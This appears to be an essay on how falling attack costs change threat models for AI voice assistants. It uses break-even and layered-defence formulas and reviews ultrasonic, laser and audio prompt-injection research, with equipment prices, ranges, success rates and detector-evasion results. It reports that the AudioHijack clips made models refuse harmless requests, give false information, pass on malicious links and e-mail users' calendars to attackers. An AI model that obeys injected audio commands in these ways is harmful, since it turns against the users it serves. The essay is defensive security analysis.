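# How falling attack costs should change threat models for deployed AI assistants

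## What an attack costs and when it pays

A deployed assistant is an AI system in public use that takes spoken or written requests and can act for its user, for example by sending messages, buying goods or unlocking doors. The people responsible for its security work from a threat model, a written account of what they are protecting, from whom and against which attacks, and which attacks they have excluded as unrealistic. They often exclude attacks because of cost. If an attack requires laboratory equipment, a specialist or someone standing outside the victim's window, they can reasonably guess that hardly anyone will try it. Once the equipment gets cheap or somebody starts selling the method ready-made, the exclusion may be wrong even if the assistant hasn't changed.

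Some of these attacks are specific to assistants. A covert audio attack uses sound or another signal that a device takes as a command but people nearby do not notice or understand. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads or hears, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. A covert audio attack may need a device near the victim, while a prompt injection can arrive by email, and this makes a large difference to what each one costs.

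### What an assistant can do

An assistant's value to a thief depends roughly on what it has permission to do, and those permissions have been growing. Amazon (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of customers use the new versions of Alexa, its voice assistant. The latest Echo Dot speaker, which costs $99.99, is the first Echo Dot with a built-in hub that connects Alexa to lights, locks and thermostats. A more expensive speaker with a camera can recognise a box of cereal and help its owner reorder it.

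Alexa can spend money, too. According to iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026), the tools that Amazon offers to outside developers now include a wallet for voice purchases. Wilmot (2026), in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, reported the addition of travel booking in October. A month later Tate (2026), in *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*, reported that customers in the United States would be able to shop by text message, at first by invitation. (A request by text needs nobody within earshot of a speaker, which is convenient for the customer and worth a line in the threat model.)

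The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) covers "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", which it describes as products that process spoken or written requests in natural language to give access to other services or control connected devices in the home. They count as "important" products, which face stricter conformity checks than ordinary connected goods. Smart door locks have their own category, and browsers with built-in AI agents fall under the browser category. All manufacturers must carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment that considers the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use and how long they expect it to stay in use. The expected length of use makes it harder to justify an assessment based on today's prices, because a speaker bought this year may still be controlling a lock long after those prices have changed.

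### How attacks get left out

The contents list of *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards body ETSI, gives a fair idea of what a threat model contains. The security analysis has headings for assets, risk factors, assumptions and threats, followed by one for the risks that the standard does and does not cover. Assets are whatever is worth protecting, such as a payment account or the lock on the front door. Each threat comes from a threat actor, a person or group that might attack, whom threat modelers describe by motive, money, skill and access. Assumptions are what the modelers take as given, and most decisions to exclude a risk depend on them.

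The maker of a voice-controlled lock might list burglars as a threat actor, notice that a command shouted through the letterbox would open the door, and require a spoken code, but leave out inaudible commands because the equipment is expensive and has to be close to the house. These two reasons can stop being true at different times, and a maker who wrote only "unrealistic" will have trouble noticing when either does. Evaluators have a more exact measure, a standardised score called attack potential, based on time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment.

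Outside high-assurance settings, defenders can reasonably leave some attacks out of a threat model, though this may look negligent. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, first published in 2014, Herley (2016) quotes the stricter rule that a secure system must defend against all possible attacks. Suppose that two billion people use the internet and that there are two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers worldwide at the time. Users then outnumber attackers a thousand to one, so they cannot each be facing a determined attacker who tries every method in turn. Herley accepts the strict rule for high-assurance settings, but it is useless as general advice because any partial defense counts the same as none, which leaves a defender no basis for choosing what to do first.

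Herley's replacement is a profit condition. For an attacker who wants money, the average gain across failed and successful attempts has to exceed the cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a related paper, gives an example in which knowing the name of somebody's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

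From the profit condition Herley derives some grounds for neglecting an attack. It poses less of a threat if attackers cannot tell worthwhile targets from worthless ones, if worthwhile targets are rare, or if access is hard to turn into money. His example of rarity is spying at close quarters on a screen, a printer or a keyboard. He supposes that perhaps one such device in 100,000 would repay the effort. An attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts would then have to find some visible sign that is 5,000 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. (By way of comparison, he notes that a mammogram result is only about 14.5 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without.)

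A threat model's author could use this reasoning to leave out covert audio attacks. The reasoning is good as far as it goes, but the figure of one in 100,000 is a guess, and the need to be close applies to particular equipment at a particular date. Herley concedes that errors are unavoidable and that some judgements will have to be made retroactively, with defenders giving an attack higher priority once criminals are plainly profiting from it. This works tolerably well for software that its maker can patch overnight, but less well for a door that an assistant can unlock.

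### Fixed and marginal cost

An attack can be too expensive because of its fixed cost or its marginal cost. The fixed cost is what an attacker spends once, before the first victim, on equipment, development and learning. The marginal cost is what each further attempt costs, including labour, travel and the risk of getting caught.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) bases its account of internet crime on this difference. Herley calls an attack scalable if it costs almost the same however many users it reaches. Other attacks require effort for each user. Phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages that imitate a bank or a shop, is the standard scalable case. Once a phisher has the infrastructure, ten million emails cost little more than five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explained when Herley presented the paper. Herley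 summarized the phisher's best policy as "you attack everyone as often as possible." An attack that requires someone to be near the victim is at the other extreme, because a million visits cost vastly more than one.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to understand. A person can buy or copy a commoditised attack ready-made and use it without understanding it, whereas somebody has to adapt a tailored attack to a single victim or a small group. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) calls the first kind "commodified" and gives the example of the exploit kit, a package of working break-in methods that criminals buy on underground markets. The kit's sellers have no interest in any one victim. They refresh it when its success rate across all targets falls too low to be commercially viable, which is one reason why attackers exploit so few known weaknesses on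 a large scale. In a tailored attack, the attacker starts without knowing the layout of the victim's network, and reconnaissance can take weeks or months.

A commoditised attack has a lower fixed cost than a tailored one, because the developer spreads that cost over many buyers, and it requires almost no skill to use. The effort and risk of carrying out each attack may stay the same. For example, a burglar who buys a ready-made tool for opening doors doesn't have to invent one, but still has to travel to the house and risk being caught.

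Tailoring attacks has been expensive mainly because people had to do it by hand. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, 2025) observe that attackers have almost always had to choose between attacking one valuable target in depth and attacking millions of low-value ones broadly. They expect language models to ease this trade-off by doing the work cheaply.

### The break-even number of attempts

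Carlini and colleagues work from a formula that they adapted from earlier research on ransomware and describe as a toy model:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims affected) − cost of finding the weakness and developing the exploit

The last term is a fixed cost, which helps explain who gets attacked. An exploit, meaning a working way of using a weakness, is probably much cheaper to develop for a program with 10,000 users than for one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals go after the popular program. The fixed cost also pushes them towards crude methods that work on everybody, such as locking all of a victim's files and demanding payment, because working out what each victim would pay most to protect has required a person's time.

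The formula keeps marginal cost out of sight, inside "profit per exploit". Bringing it into the open takes one step of algebra. Let F be the fixed cost, c the marginal cost of an attempt, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and g the gain from a success. An attacker who makes n attempts can expect pn victims. Each victim brings in g but has taken, on average, 1/p attempts to find, at a cost of c/p. Profit per victim is therefore g − c/p, and the value of the whole campaign is

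pn × (g − c/p) − F = n(p·g − c) − F

Setting this to zero gives the number of attempts at which the attacker has recovered the outlay:

n = F / (p·g − c)

The answer is meaningful only if p·g is larger than c. Otherwise the attacker loses money on average with each attempt, and making more attempts increases the expected loss.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. The first attacker owns $400 worth of equipment and has to carry it to each victim, so each attempt costs $50 in travel, time and risk. Three in ten attempts succeed, and each success yields $100. The second attacker works remotely and has also spent $400, but each attempt costs one cent. One in a thousand attempts succeeds, and each success yields $20.

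| Invented case | F | c | p | g | Average result per attempt | Attempts to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting each victim | $400 | $50 | 0.3 | $100 | −$20 | Never |
| Visiting, with free equipment | $0 | $50 | 0.3 | $100 | −$20 | Never |
| Visiting, at half the cost per visit | $400 | $25 | 0.3 | $100 | +$5 | 80 |
| Remote | $400 | $0.01 | 0.001 | $20 | +$0.01 | 40,000 |
| Remote, with half the success rate | $400 | $0.01 | 0.0005 | $20 | $0 | Never |

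The remote attacker succeeds 300 times less often than the visitor and gains a fifth as much from each success, but still has the more profitable attack. The remote attacker breaks even after 40,000 attempts, which yield on average 40 victims and $800, enough to cover $400 for the attempts and $400 for equipment. The visitor never breaks even. Free equipment would not change that, because the equipment cost F is not part of the condition p·g > c. Halving the cost of a visit would help immediately. For an attacker who needs many victims, removing travel and labour can therefore matter more than any fall in hardware prices, and a threat model based only on those prices would overlook this.

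The remote attacker's margin is also very thin, at one cent per attempt. A filter that halves the success rate would eliminate it, as would a charge of one cent per message. Herley mentions such small charges as an old proposal against spam, and he warns against rounding marginal cost down to zero. He argues that if attempts cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and we would have to explain why there is so little spam. An attack that reaches millions of people is also easily noticed and attracts defenders and rival criminals, so p and g are likely to fall as n rises. And n cannot exceed the number of targets within reach, so an attack that needs 40,000 attempts is no use against a product with 5,000 owners.

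Estimates of an attacker's gain deserve as much suspicion as estimates of the cost. When Herley was writing, stolen bank passwords sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar, because banks can reverse most transfers and a thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the reversible payment and sends on an irreversible one. The supply of mules limited how much thieves could take, and stealing more passwords didn't raise that limit. The g in the formula is the gain that remains after these difficulties. An assistant that can pay for things itself might spare a thief some of them, though how much it helps depends on whether anyone can cancel the purchase.

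### Trying the same target again

The break-even formula spreads the attempts over many victims. An attacker may prefer to try one target repeatedly, and in that case the gain comes only once, however many attempts get through. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, adapted a Cold War model of weapons deployment to this situation. If each of y independent attempts breaches the system with probability s, the attacker's expected profit is

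G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − c·y

where G is the gain. They show that a rational attacker makes no attempt at all unless s is above 1 − e^(−c/G). When an attempt costs a tenth of the gain, that threshold is about 9.5%, and a target that is harder to breach than that is left in peace. When an attempt costs a thousandth of the gain, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Cheaper attempts therefore bring well-defended targets into play, in addition to producing more attacks on weak ones. Persistence has a ceiling, too: over all possible levels of vulnerability, the attacker's spending never exceeds about 37% of the gain.

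All this assumes the attempts are independent, and often they are not. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that when automated attackers repeat one technique against a target, the target's defences usually stop every attempt or none. Sending an assistant a million copies of a message it ignores achieves no more than sending one. More attempts improve the attacker's chances only when they differ from one another, and Lohn expects AI to make that variation possible.

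Even then, cheap attempts do not guarantee success. Suppose that a target has k layers of defence, each of which fails with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N attempts gets through all of them is

L = 1 − (1 − q^k)^N

The chance that an attempt succeeds falls exponentially with the number of layers. With ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach. Each extra layer of that quality multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about 2.3. To offset a millionfold increase in attempts, a defender would have to add 17 such layers, or three good ones that each fail 1% of the time.

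Three layers may be manageable, but they have to be independent of the others, and Lohn acknowledges that each defence may slow processes down or annoy users. That is a serious objection for a product whose whole appeal is that people can just ask. Layers also protect much less when attackers learn. If a layer stays broken once an attacker gets past it, two layers that each fail 2% of the time take about 98 failed attempts to beat. If attempts were independent and attackers learned nothing, a breach would take 2,500 attempts on average. Layers mainly delay an attacker who learns, so the defender has to notice the attempts and repair the broken layers.

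### Getting in and making use of it

The formulas so far treat a success as one event with one payoff. But success often comes in two parts, as with the thief who has a bank password and no mule. Allodi and Etalle model the parts as separate investments. They had in mind industrial control systems, the computers that run things like power grids. An intruder may get into the office network fairly easily, then spend months looking for a way through to the machinery.

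Let V be the total value of the target to the attacker, and α the fraction of it that entry alone delivers, for instance by locking the office computers and demanding a ransom. Entry costs C1. The model treats it as certain to succeed, on the reasoning that commoditised attacks are available for the purpose, so the first stage earns αV − C1. To go further the attacker pays C2 up front and succeeds with probability p, and whatever this brings in loses value with time at a rate δ. The gain from the second stage is

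p(1 − α)V·e^(−δt) − C2

where t is how long it takes. Delay matters because a secret goes stale, or a protest misses the vote that it was meant to influence, or a small gang simply runs out of money.

Allodi and Etalle ran the model with p = 0.8, V = 1000, δ = 0.8, C1 = 100 and C2 = 200. If α is 0.2, entry alone earns 200 − 100 = 100. The second stage is worth 640·e^(−0.8t) − 200, which is 440 if the attacker could finish instantly, 88 after one unit of time and −71 after two. It reaches zero at t = ln(3.2)/0.8, or about 1.45. An intruder who expects to need longer than that does better to take the 100 and leave, and Allodi and Etalle think that activists and other attackers with few resources mostly behave this way. States have patience and money, so their δ is close to zero and the second stage is worth nearly 440 to them however long it takes.

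The units are arbitrary and the values are illustrative, so 1.45 does not mean 1.45 months. The example shows what changes the limit. If C2 fell from 200 to 20, say because software did the reconnaissance, the attacker could take up to 4.3 units of time and still profit. A threat model that excludes an attack because "they would get in but could do nothing with it" relies on C2 and t, and a fall in the cost of entry does not change either of them.

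The first stage of an attack on an assistant is getting it to accept a command, and the second is turning that into something valuable. How the value splits between them depends largely on the product. If the assistant can only play music and read out appointments, most of the value comes from the second stage. If it can make payments or open the door, entry delivers nearly all the value, so α is close to 1. On the numbers above, the second stage stops being worthwhile at any speed once α reaches 0.75. That would help a power company whose office network holds little of value, but not the owner of an assistant that can make payments, because the intruder doesn't need a second stage. If an attack was excluded because its second stage was too slow, adding a permission can therefore undo that exclusion, even if nobody's costs fall.

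### Motives that the arithmetic leaves out

Most of these models assume an attacker who wants money and will stop when there is none to be made. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this and list the motives they set aside. Curiosity drove some of the early attacks on the internet, and ideology drove the 1996 defacement of the US Department of Justice's website, which intruders relabelled the "Department of Injustice". Other people attack to disrupt a service or steal trade secrets, and governments attack for national security. Carlini and colleagues leave states out because, they argue, states already have all the resources they need, so the language models of 2025 would have added little. That argument is reasonable for states, but it does not cover people who attack out of curiosity or spite. They may have very little money, so a lower price could determine whether they attack at all.

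An attack can do harm even if it earns the attacker little. Herley discusses the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Herley argues that they would have struggled to make any money from this, and he is probably right.

Letting g stand for satisfaction might rescue the formulas. Allodi and Etalle partly do this by defining V as whatever the attacker values. A human rights activist may value defacing a website and have no interest in customers' private data, while a business competitor has the opposite preference. The logic still holds, but we can no longer put numbers in the formulas. Researchers can add up a criminal's takings from the traces they leave, but there are no published figures for what revenge is worth to an attacker.

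None of these models includes intimate control, meaning the use of a device to watch or dominate a partner, a former partner or a relative, and including it changes more than the value of g. This attacker wants one particular victim and does not have to search. He or she may live in the house, or have lived there, so travel costs nothing, and may know the passwords or have set up the speaker. With a single attempt on a single person, the condition for attacking becomes p·g > F + c, so the fixed cost, which dropped out for the mass attacker, matters again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth $500 to the attacker, the chance of success is one half and the marginal cost is zero. The attempt is then worth $250 on average, so the attack pays if the equipment costs $100 but not if it costs $400.

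## Commands that people cannot hear: from laboratory equipment to ordinary speakers

Voice assistants can respond to sounds that people cannot hear. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2017) demonstrated this with ultrasound on 16 devices running seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa. The attacks made an iPhone start a video call, put a phone into airplane mode and interfered with an Audi's navigation system. Earlier researchers had disguised commands as garbled noise, which a person could at least notice. Ultrasound undermined a common assumption among designers that an alert owner would catch anyone talking to the device.

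The equipment for one version of the covert audio attack cost a few dollars from the start, so these attacks are a good test of whether a low price alone attracts criminals.

### Ultrasound at close range

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests with a laboratory signal generator and a specialised loudspeaker, on a table facing the target's microphone. They also built a portable version around a Samsung smartphone. The extra parts (an amplifier, a small ultrasonic speaker and a battery) cost less than $3, not including the phone. Most phones of the time would not have been suitable.

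The portable version worked from up to 27 cm away, which is nearly close enough for an attacker to pick up the phone. The bench equipment could reach farther, but its maximum distance varied from 2 cm to 175 cm depending on the target. Only an iPhone 4s, an Apple Watch and an Amazon Echo responded from more than a metre away. The differences came mainly from the microphones and other audio hardware, so an attacker would benefit from first buying and studying the same model of device as the victim's.

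Background noise was another limit. With simulated office noise, an Apple Watch obeyed "turn on airplane mode" every time. With café noise it obeyed 80% of the time, and with street noise 30%. The wake phrase is shorter and still worked 90% of the time in the street. (The researchers counted a command as successful only if the device got every word right, which is stricter than an attacker would need to be.)

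In the break-even formula, F had fallen by 2017 to a phone and a few dollars, plus the time of someone who could copy the work. But c was still high, because each attempt needed a person or a planted speaker within arm's length of the target. Like the hypothetical burglar with free equipment, this attacker would gain almost nothing from a further drop in F.

Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Light Commands* that another team soon extended the range to about 7.6 metres in open space, but needed an array of 61 speakers. Windows and other barriers shortened this range.

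### Laser light through a window

In November 2019, Sugawara and colleagues announced that they could give commands with a laser instead of sound, because the tiny microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. All 17 devices they tested were susceptible. A beam no stronger than the legal limit for an American laser pointer controlled two smart speakers, a Google Home and an Echo Plus, from 110 metres away, the length of the longest corridor available. The phones and the tablet needed a stronger beam and responded from between 5 and 20 metres.

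The scientific-grade laser driver, which controls the beam, cost about $1,500. The team then looked for cheaper parts, and its Light Commands website lists a laser pointer for $13.99 to $17.99, a driver for $339 and an amplifier for $27.99, or about $380 in total. In the paper, a low-cost set-up of this kind reached 15 metres, and 110 metres with a telephoto lens, which adds $199.95. These prices exclude a laptop to play the commands, a good tripod and something to see the target with.

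The attacker could now be outside the building. In one test, run at night for safety, the researchers put a Google Home on a fourth-floor window sill and aimed a beam at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. It was windy and the beam wobbled, but the commands got through a closed double-glazed window.

For this attack, the attacker needs a clear view of the device, has to know where its microphone is, and must keep a small spot of light on the microphone. A broader beam made aiming easier but reached only about 10 metres. Thick cloth over the microphone may stop the light. The owner might also see the spot, notice the device light up, or hear it reply. Success fell abruptly with distance. A Google Home Mini accepted nearly every command at 20 metres. At 25 metres it accepted "open the garage door" ten times out of ten but never accepted a command to buy something, and at 27 metres it accepted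 no commands.

The attacker's gains depended on what the owner had connected. Smart speakers would carry out most commands in any voice, and phones checked the voice only for the wake phrase. Garage doors often needed no further authentication. One popular smart lock required a PIN but allowed unlimited wrong guesses, so a synthetic voice could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 36 hours. Alexa's own PIN check, by contrast, stopped after three wrong attempts. The researchers could unlock a Tesla and start the engine of a Ford through voice commands alone, but they could not drive either one away.

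The equipment cost over a hundred times as much as DolphinAttack's, but the attack was more practical because the attacker no longer had to enter the victim's home or brush past the victim's pocket. The attacker still had to find a vantage point, set up the equipment and aim at one household for each attempt, so each attempt took less effort than before but still far more than sending an email.

### Using the victim's own speaker

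SurfingAttack, published in 2020, sent ultrasound through solid material instead of air, so it did not need a line of sight to the target, according to the comparison of earlier attacks in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, by Xia, Chen and Xu. They give no range for the attack and note that it still required a special transducer, which turns an electrical signal into vibrations. Presumably, someone had to place the transducer on the same table or shelf as the device.

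In 2023, Xia and colleagues presented NUIT, an attack that plays through a speaker the victim already owns, so the attacker needs no special equipment and can be anywhere. In one form, a phone plays the hidden command and its own microphone picks it up. In the other, one device, such as a computer showing a web page, plays the command and an assistant on another device carries it out. The greatest distance they report is 4.6 metres, enough to cross most living rooms.

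Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2017 that somebody could hide commands in an online video and let viewers' own devices play them. Anyone who left covert audio out of a threat model because an attacker had to be nearby had six years' notice that this requirement might change.

With no special hardware to buy, the attacker's only fixed cost is preparing the audio and an app, website or video to carry it. The attacker then has to get people to install the app or visit the page, as in other online fraud. Each additional victim therefore costs about as much as in phishing, although the attack still works only if the victim's surroundings allow it.

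Inaudible attacks through ordinary speakers often won't work. The microphone has to be within range, and nobody should be using the assistant. If the device checks the owner's voice, the attacker needs a sample or imitation of the wake phrase. When the speaker and microphone are on the same device, the assistant lowers the device's volume as soon as it hears the wake phrase, which leaves little time for the rest of the command. It may also answer aloud. With their attack, NUIT, Xia and colleagues could keep both the command and the reply silent on a single device with Siri, but not with Alexa, Google Assistant or Cortana. The iPhone 6 Plus, an older phone, resisted NUIT, as it had largely resisted DolphinAttack, because its microphone circuit amplifies sound weakly. Xia and colleagues advise against copying this as a defence because it also makes the assistant worse at hearing its owner.

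Children might hear NUIT commands that are inaudible to adults. The attack relies partly on the highest pitches that ordinary speakers can play, which Zhang and colleagues had avoided because children can still hear them.

Distance also reduces the value of some attacks. Xia and colleagues illustrate both forms of NUIT with a smart lock, but an attacker in another country gains nothing from opening a front door unless an accomplice is standing outside, which brings back the cost of travel. The attacker can, however, collect payments, messages and files remotely, so a maker assessing which permissions this development affects most should probably look at those before the lock.

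### An $11.30 controller

The equipment for the laser attack seemed to get much cheaper in 2024. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) replaced the earlier driver and amplifier with a small controller that costs as little as $11.30 (*Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*). They report that the attack worked on all 29 models they tested, including an iPhone 15 and the control panel of a Tesla Model Y. They also opened one of the Tesla's windows by aiming the laser at microphones inside the car.

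The $11.30 covers only the controller chip, not the lasers, and this attack often needs several. Many newer devices compare the signals from their microphones and ignore a command that reaches only one. According to Shi and colleagues, 18 of the 29 device models responded only when light hit several microphones at once, and a speaker with six microphones needed at least four lasers, each aimed at a different microphone opening. The attack also required more than 400 milliwatts of power, about 80 times the limit for a laser pointer. Three of the devices had accepted much weaker beams in the earlier study, and Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that manufacturers had strengthened those devices.

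They reported tests at distances of only about 1.5 to 2.5 metres. To reach a device inside a building, they mounted the equipment on a drone, and they acknowledge that keeping a drone steady enough is difficult. The electronics had become cheaper but the targets had become harder to attack, so it isn't clear that a successful attack cost less in 2024 than in 2019.

| Attack | Published price | What the price leaves out | Longest reported reach | What has to be near the victim |
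|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack, 2017 | Under $3 | The phone | 27 cm (175 cm with bench equipment) | The attacker or a planted speaker |
| Light Commands, 2019 | About $380, or $580 with a lens | Laptop, tripod, telescope | 15 m, or 110 m with a lens | Someone with a clear view of the device |
| SurfingAttack, 2020 | – | – | – | A special transducer |
| NUIT, 2023 | No special equipment | Preparing and spreading the audio | 4.6 m from speaker to microphone | The victim's own speaker |
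| Laser array, 2024 | $11.30 | Lasers, mounting, drone | About 2.5 m | Several lasers with a clear view |

The prices do not fall steadily. Anyone whose threat model tracked only the price column would have been alarmed in 2017 and again in 2024, but might have missed NUIT, which required no purchase.

### From equipment to computing

Many newer assistants use an audio-language model, a single AI system that takes in sound and text together instead of first transcribing speech. Chen, Wang and colleagues altered recordings so that these models followed an attacker's instructions, while the recordings still sounded much like ordinary ones. They describe their method, AudioHijack, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). It is both a covert audio attack and a prompt injection.

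The user unknowingly delivers the attack, for instance by asking an assistant to transcribe a recorded meeting or identify a piece of music. Assistants that listen in on online meetings are also exposed to whatever other participants play, and some agents fetch audio from web pages and messages on their own. The attacker controls the recording but does not know what the user will ask, so Chen and colleagues tested each clip with requests they had not used in preparing it, which they call "unseen user contexts".

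The researchers tested 13 models. In the main experiment, they tried to make each model give ten different responses, using 100 unseen requests for each response. This made 13,000 trials. Among other things, the attacks made models refuse harmless requests, give false information or pass on malicious links. The average success rate ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to manipulate, with success rates of 15% to 42%.

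Three of the models could also use tools, and the researchers tried to make them search the web, download a file, or read the user's calendar and e-mail its contents to someone. The average success rate was 96% for one version of the web search and 79% for the calendar task, which took two steps. These are the highest and lowest averages in the paper. The calendar attack succeeded in 95% of trials with one model and 83% with another, but in only 59% with Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, which often requested confirmation from the user before sending the e-mail. This simple check was useful, but it was left to the model when to request confirmation, and the attack still succeeded in most trials.

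Preparing a one-minute clip took 32 minutes on two data-centre GPUs, the processors that run AI models. This was for the smallest of the 13 models and a fairly simple goal, making the model behave as if it could not hear. A ten-minute clip took 107 minutes. Success fell from 97% to 58%, although the researchers got it back up to 89%.

They report the computing time but not a price. Two GPUs running for 32 minutes use about 1.07 GPU-hours, so at an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, the computing for the clip would cost about $1.07. A target that took fifty times as long would cost about $53, less than a sixth of the price of the Light Commands driver.

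An attacker pays for computing time only once per clip, because the same clip can go to any number of people. The only other upfront requirement is expertise. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so later attackers don't have to invent the method. But running research software against a new model still takes skill, so the attack is some way from being commoditised.

### Results against commercial agents

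AudioHijack requires access to a model's weights, its internal parameters. Many developers publish these, and some also sell services based on the same or closely related models. The researchers used open models to prepare audio clips, then sent the clips to three commercial agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended behaviour.

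| Intended behaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as if it could not hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Taking on another identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

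For the first two agents, the researchers had an open version of essentially the same model. For Voxtral-Small, they used clips prepared on its smaller sibling, Voxtral-Mini, which processes sound the same way but has a different language model. Success was lower on every row than for Voxtral-Mini, and a malicious link, which has to be exactly right, got through only 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their clips do not yet transfer well between models, particularly unrelated ones.

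These percentages also come from a favourable selection of trials. For each behaviour, the researchers chose 50 trials that had already succeeded on the open model and repeated them on the commercial agent. A real attacker could also test clips beforehand, but could not choose what the victim would ask.

Chen and colleagues sent the clips to the agents as files through an API, the interface that software developers use. They did not play the clips through a loudspeaker or record them with a microphone, so we don't know from this study whether the clips would still work in a living room with a television on. They did not test phones or smart speakers, and leave that to future work. However, an assistant that accepts uploaded recordings normally receives audio as files, so this limitation does not apply to it.

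The results matter most to companies that build assistants on open models, which can no longer rule out this attack by assuming that outsiders cannot study the model. A company with a closed and unrelated model still has some protection. That protection would weaken if clips made for one model worked better on others, or if researchers learned to make clips using only the model's answers. Chen and colleagues suggest trying this second approach next. They reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral.

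### What the countermeasures caught

No dedicated defence existed, so the researchers adapted several from work on text-based prompt injection and older audio attacks. The one that needed the fewest resources was a warning in the model's instructions, with examples of normal and manipulated requests. For most types of misbehaviour, this reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points. It helped more against refusals and malicious links.

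The researchers also asked the model to compare its answer with the user's original request and report any mismatch. This self-check caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of harmless recordings. It did better at detecting attacks that produced plainly malicious answers than those that produced refusals, which look like something an assistant might say anyway.

Attacks are presumably rare, so with a false-alarm rate of 4%, almost all alarms would be false. Suppose that one recording in 10,000 is malicious. Among a million recordings, the self-check would catch 28 of the 100 attacks, miss the other 72, and raise about 40,000 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 1,400 would be genuine. If each alarm interrupted the user, people would quickly learn to dismiss them.

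Two other methods tested whether slightly altering a recording changed its effect on the model, which they treated as a sign of an attack. One distinguished attacks from harmless clips moderately well, but when set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, it got 21% to 36% of cases wrong. The other was not much better than guessing.

The best detector monitored how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were genuine. The second figure depends on the share of attacks in the test, and would be much lower if attacks were as rare as in the example above. When the researchers adapted the attack to evade the detector, it caught 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. The company running the model can monitor its attention, but a business that only rents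 access may not be able to.

### Whether people notice

An owner who notices something odd can cancel an order or unplug the speaker, so it matters whether people can hear a hidden command. Chen and colleagues used computed measures of sound quality to judge how well they had hidden their changes, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, asked people. They recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40, who had all passed a hearing test. The volunteers asked a phone running the Doubao assistant for the weather and a travel route while the researchers played hidden commands. The volunteers did not know when a command would come or what form it would take. Each took part in 30 trials, giving 600 judgements in all.

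People seldom noticed or understood the ultrasonic commands. Distorted commands, which sound like bursts of noise, were much easier to notice. When a command was in a dialect or a foreign language, people might well hear a voice without understanding it. Noticing a sound may not be enough to protect anyone, because someone who overhears an unfamiliar language in a café has no particular reason to suspect an attack.

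The listeners were twenty colleagues from one laboratory, a small and unusual group. They were young adults with good hearing, who should hear very high sounds better than most owners, but the group included no children. The ultrasonic commands still came from bench equipment in 2026. The study did not use AudioHijack clips, so it cannot show whether listeners would notice those.

### The record of real-world use

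None of these studies documents a crime. The people known to have used the attacks are researchers working on their own devices and accounts, and contestants in hacking competitions. Shi and colleagues first showed their laser attack at two such competitions in China, where they took over speakers that the organisers had supplied. In an undated statement on its website, the Light Commands team says it has seen no sign of malicious use.

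OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes a demonstration by researchers in China and Singapore, with no victim and no loss. An automatically generated explanation nevertheless classes it as an "AI Incident" involving direct harm, so someone counting the monitor's entries could easily mistake it for the first real attack. The summary also mentions smart speakers, but if it refers to AudioHijack, as it seems to, nobody tested any. The OECD warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

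Nine years after DolphinAttack, these sources contain no confirmed crime and no measured loss. Crimes may still have happened without being recognized. An assistant's command history may show a request to open the garage, but the transcript doesn't show whether the request came from a person, a television or a laser. Owners may well blame a family member or a mishearing, and police would have to suspect covert audio before they looked for it.

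The lack of known cases is still easy to explain without assuming that many go undetected. Until 2023, most of these attacks required someone near the victim or in sight of the device, and that person usually had simpler options. A burglar can shout a command through the letterbox. A former partner who still has a key can talk to the speaker while the house is empty, without buying a laser. Hiding the command is useful only if someone else might hear it and the attacker has no easier way in.

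This explanation fits DolphinAttack and the laser attacks better than it fits NUIT or AudioHijack, which do not need anyone nearby. Makers have only about three years of experience with NUIT to judge from, and less than a year with AudioHijack.

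## Keyless car theft: a research demonstration that became organised crime

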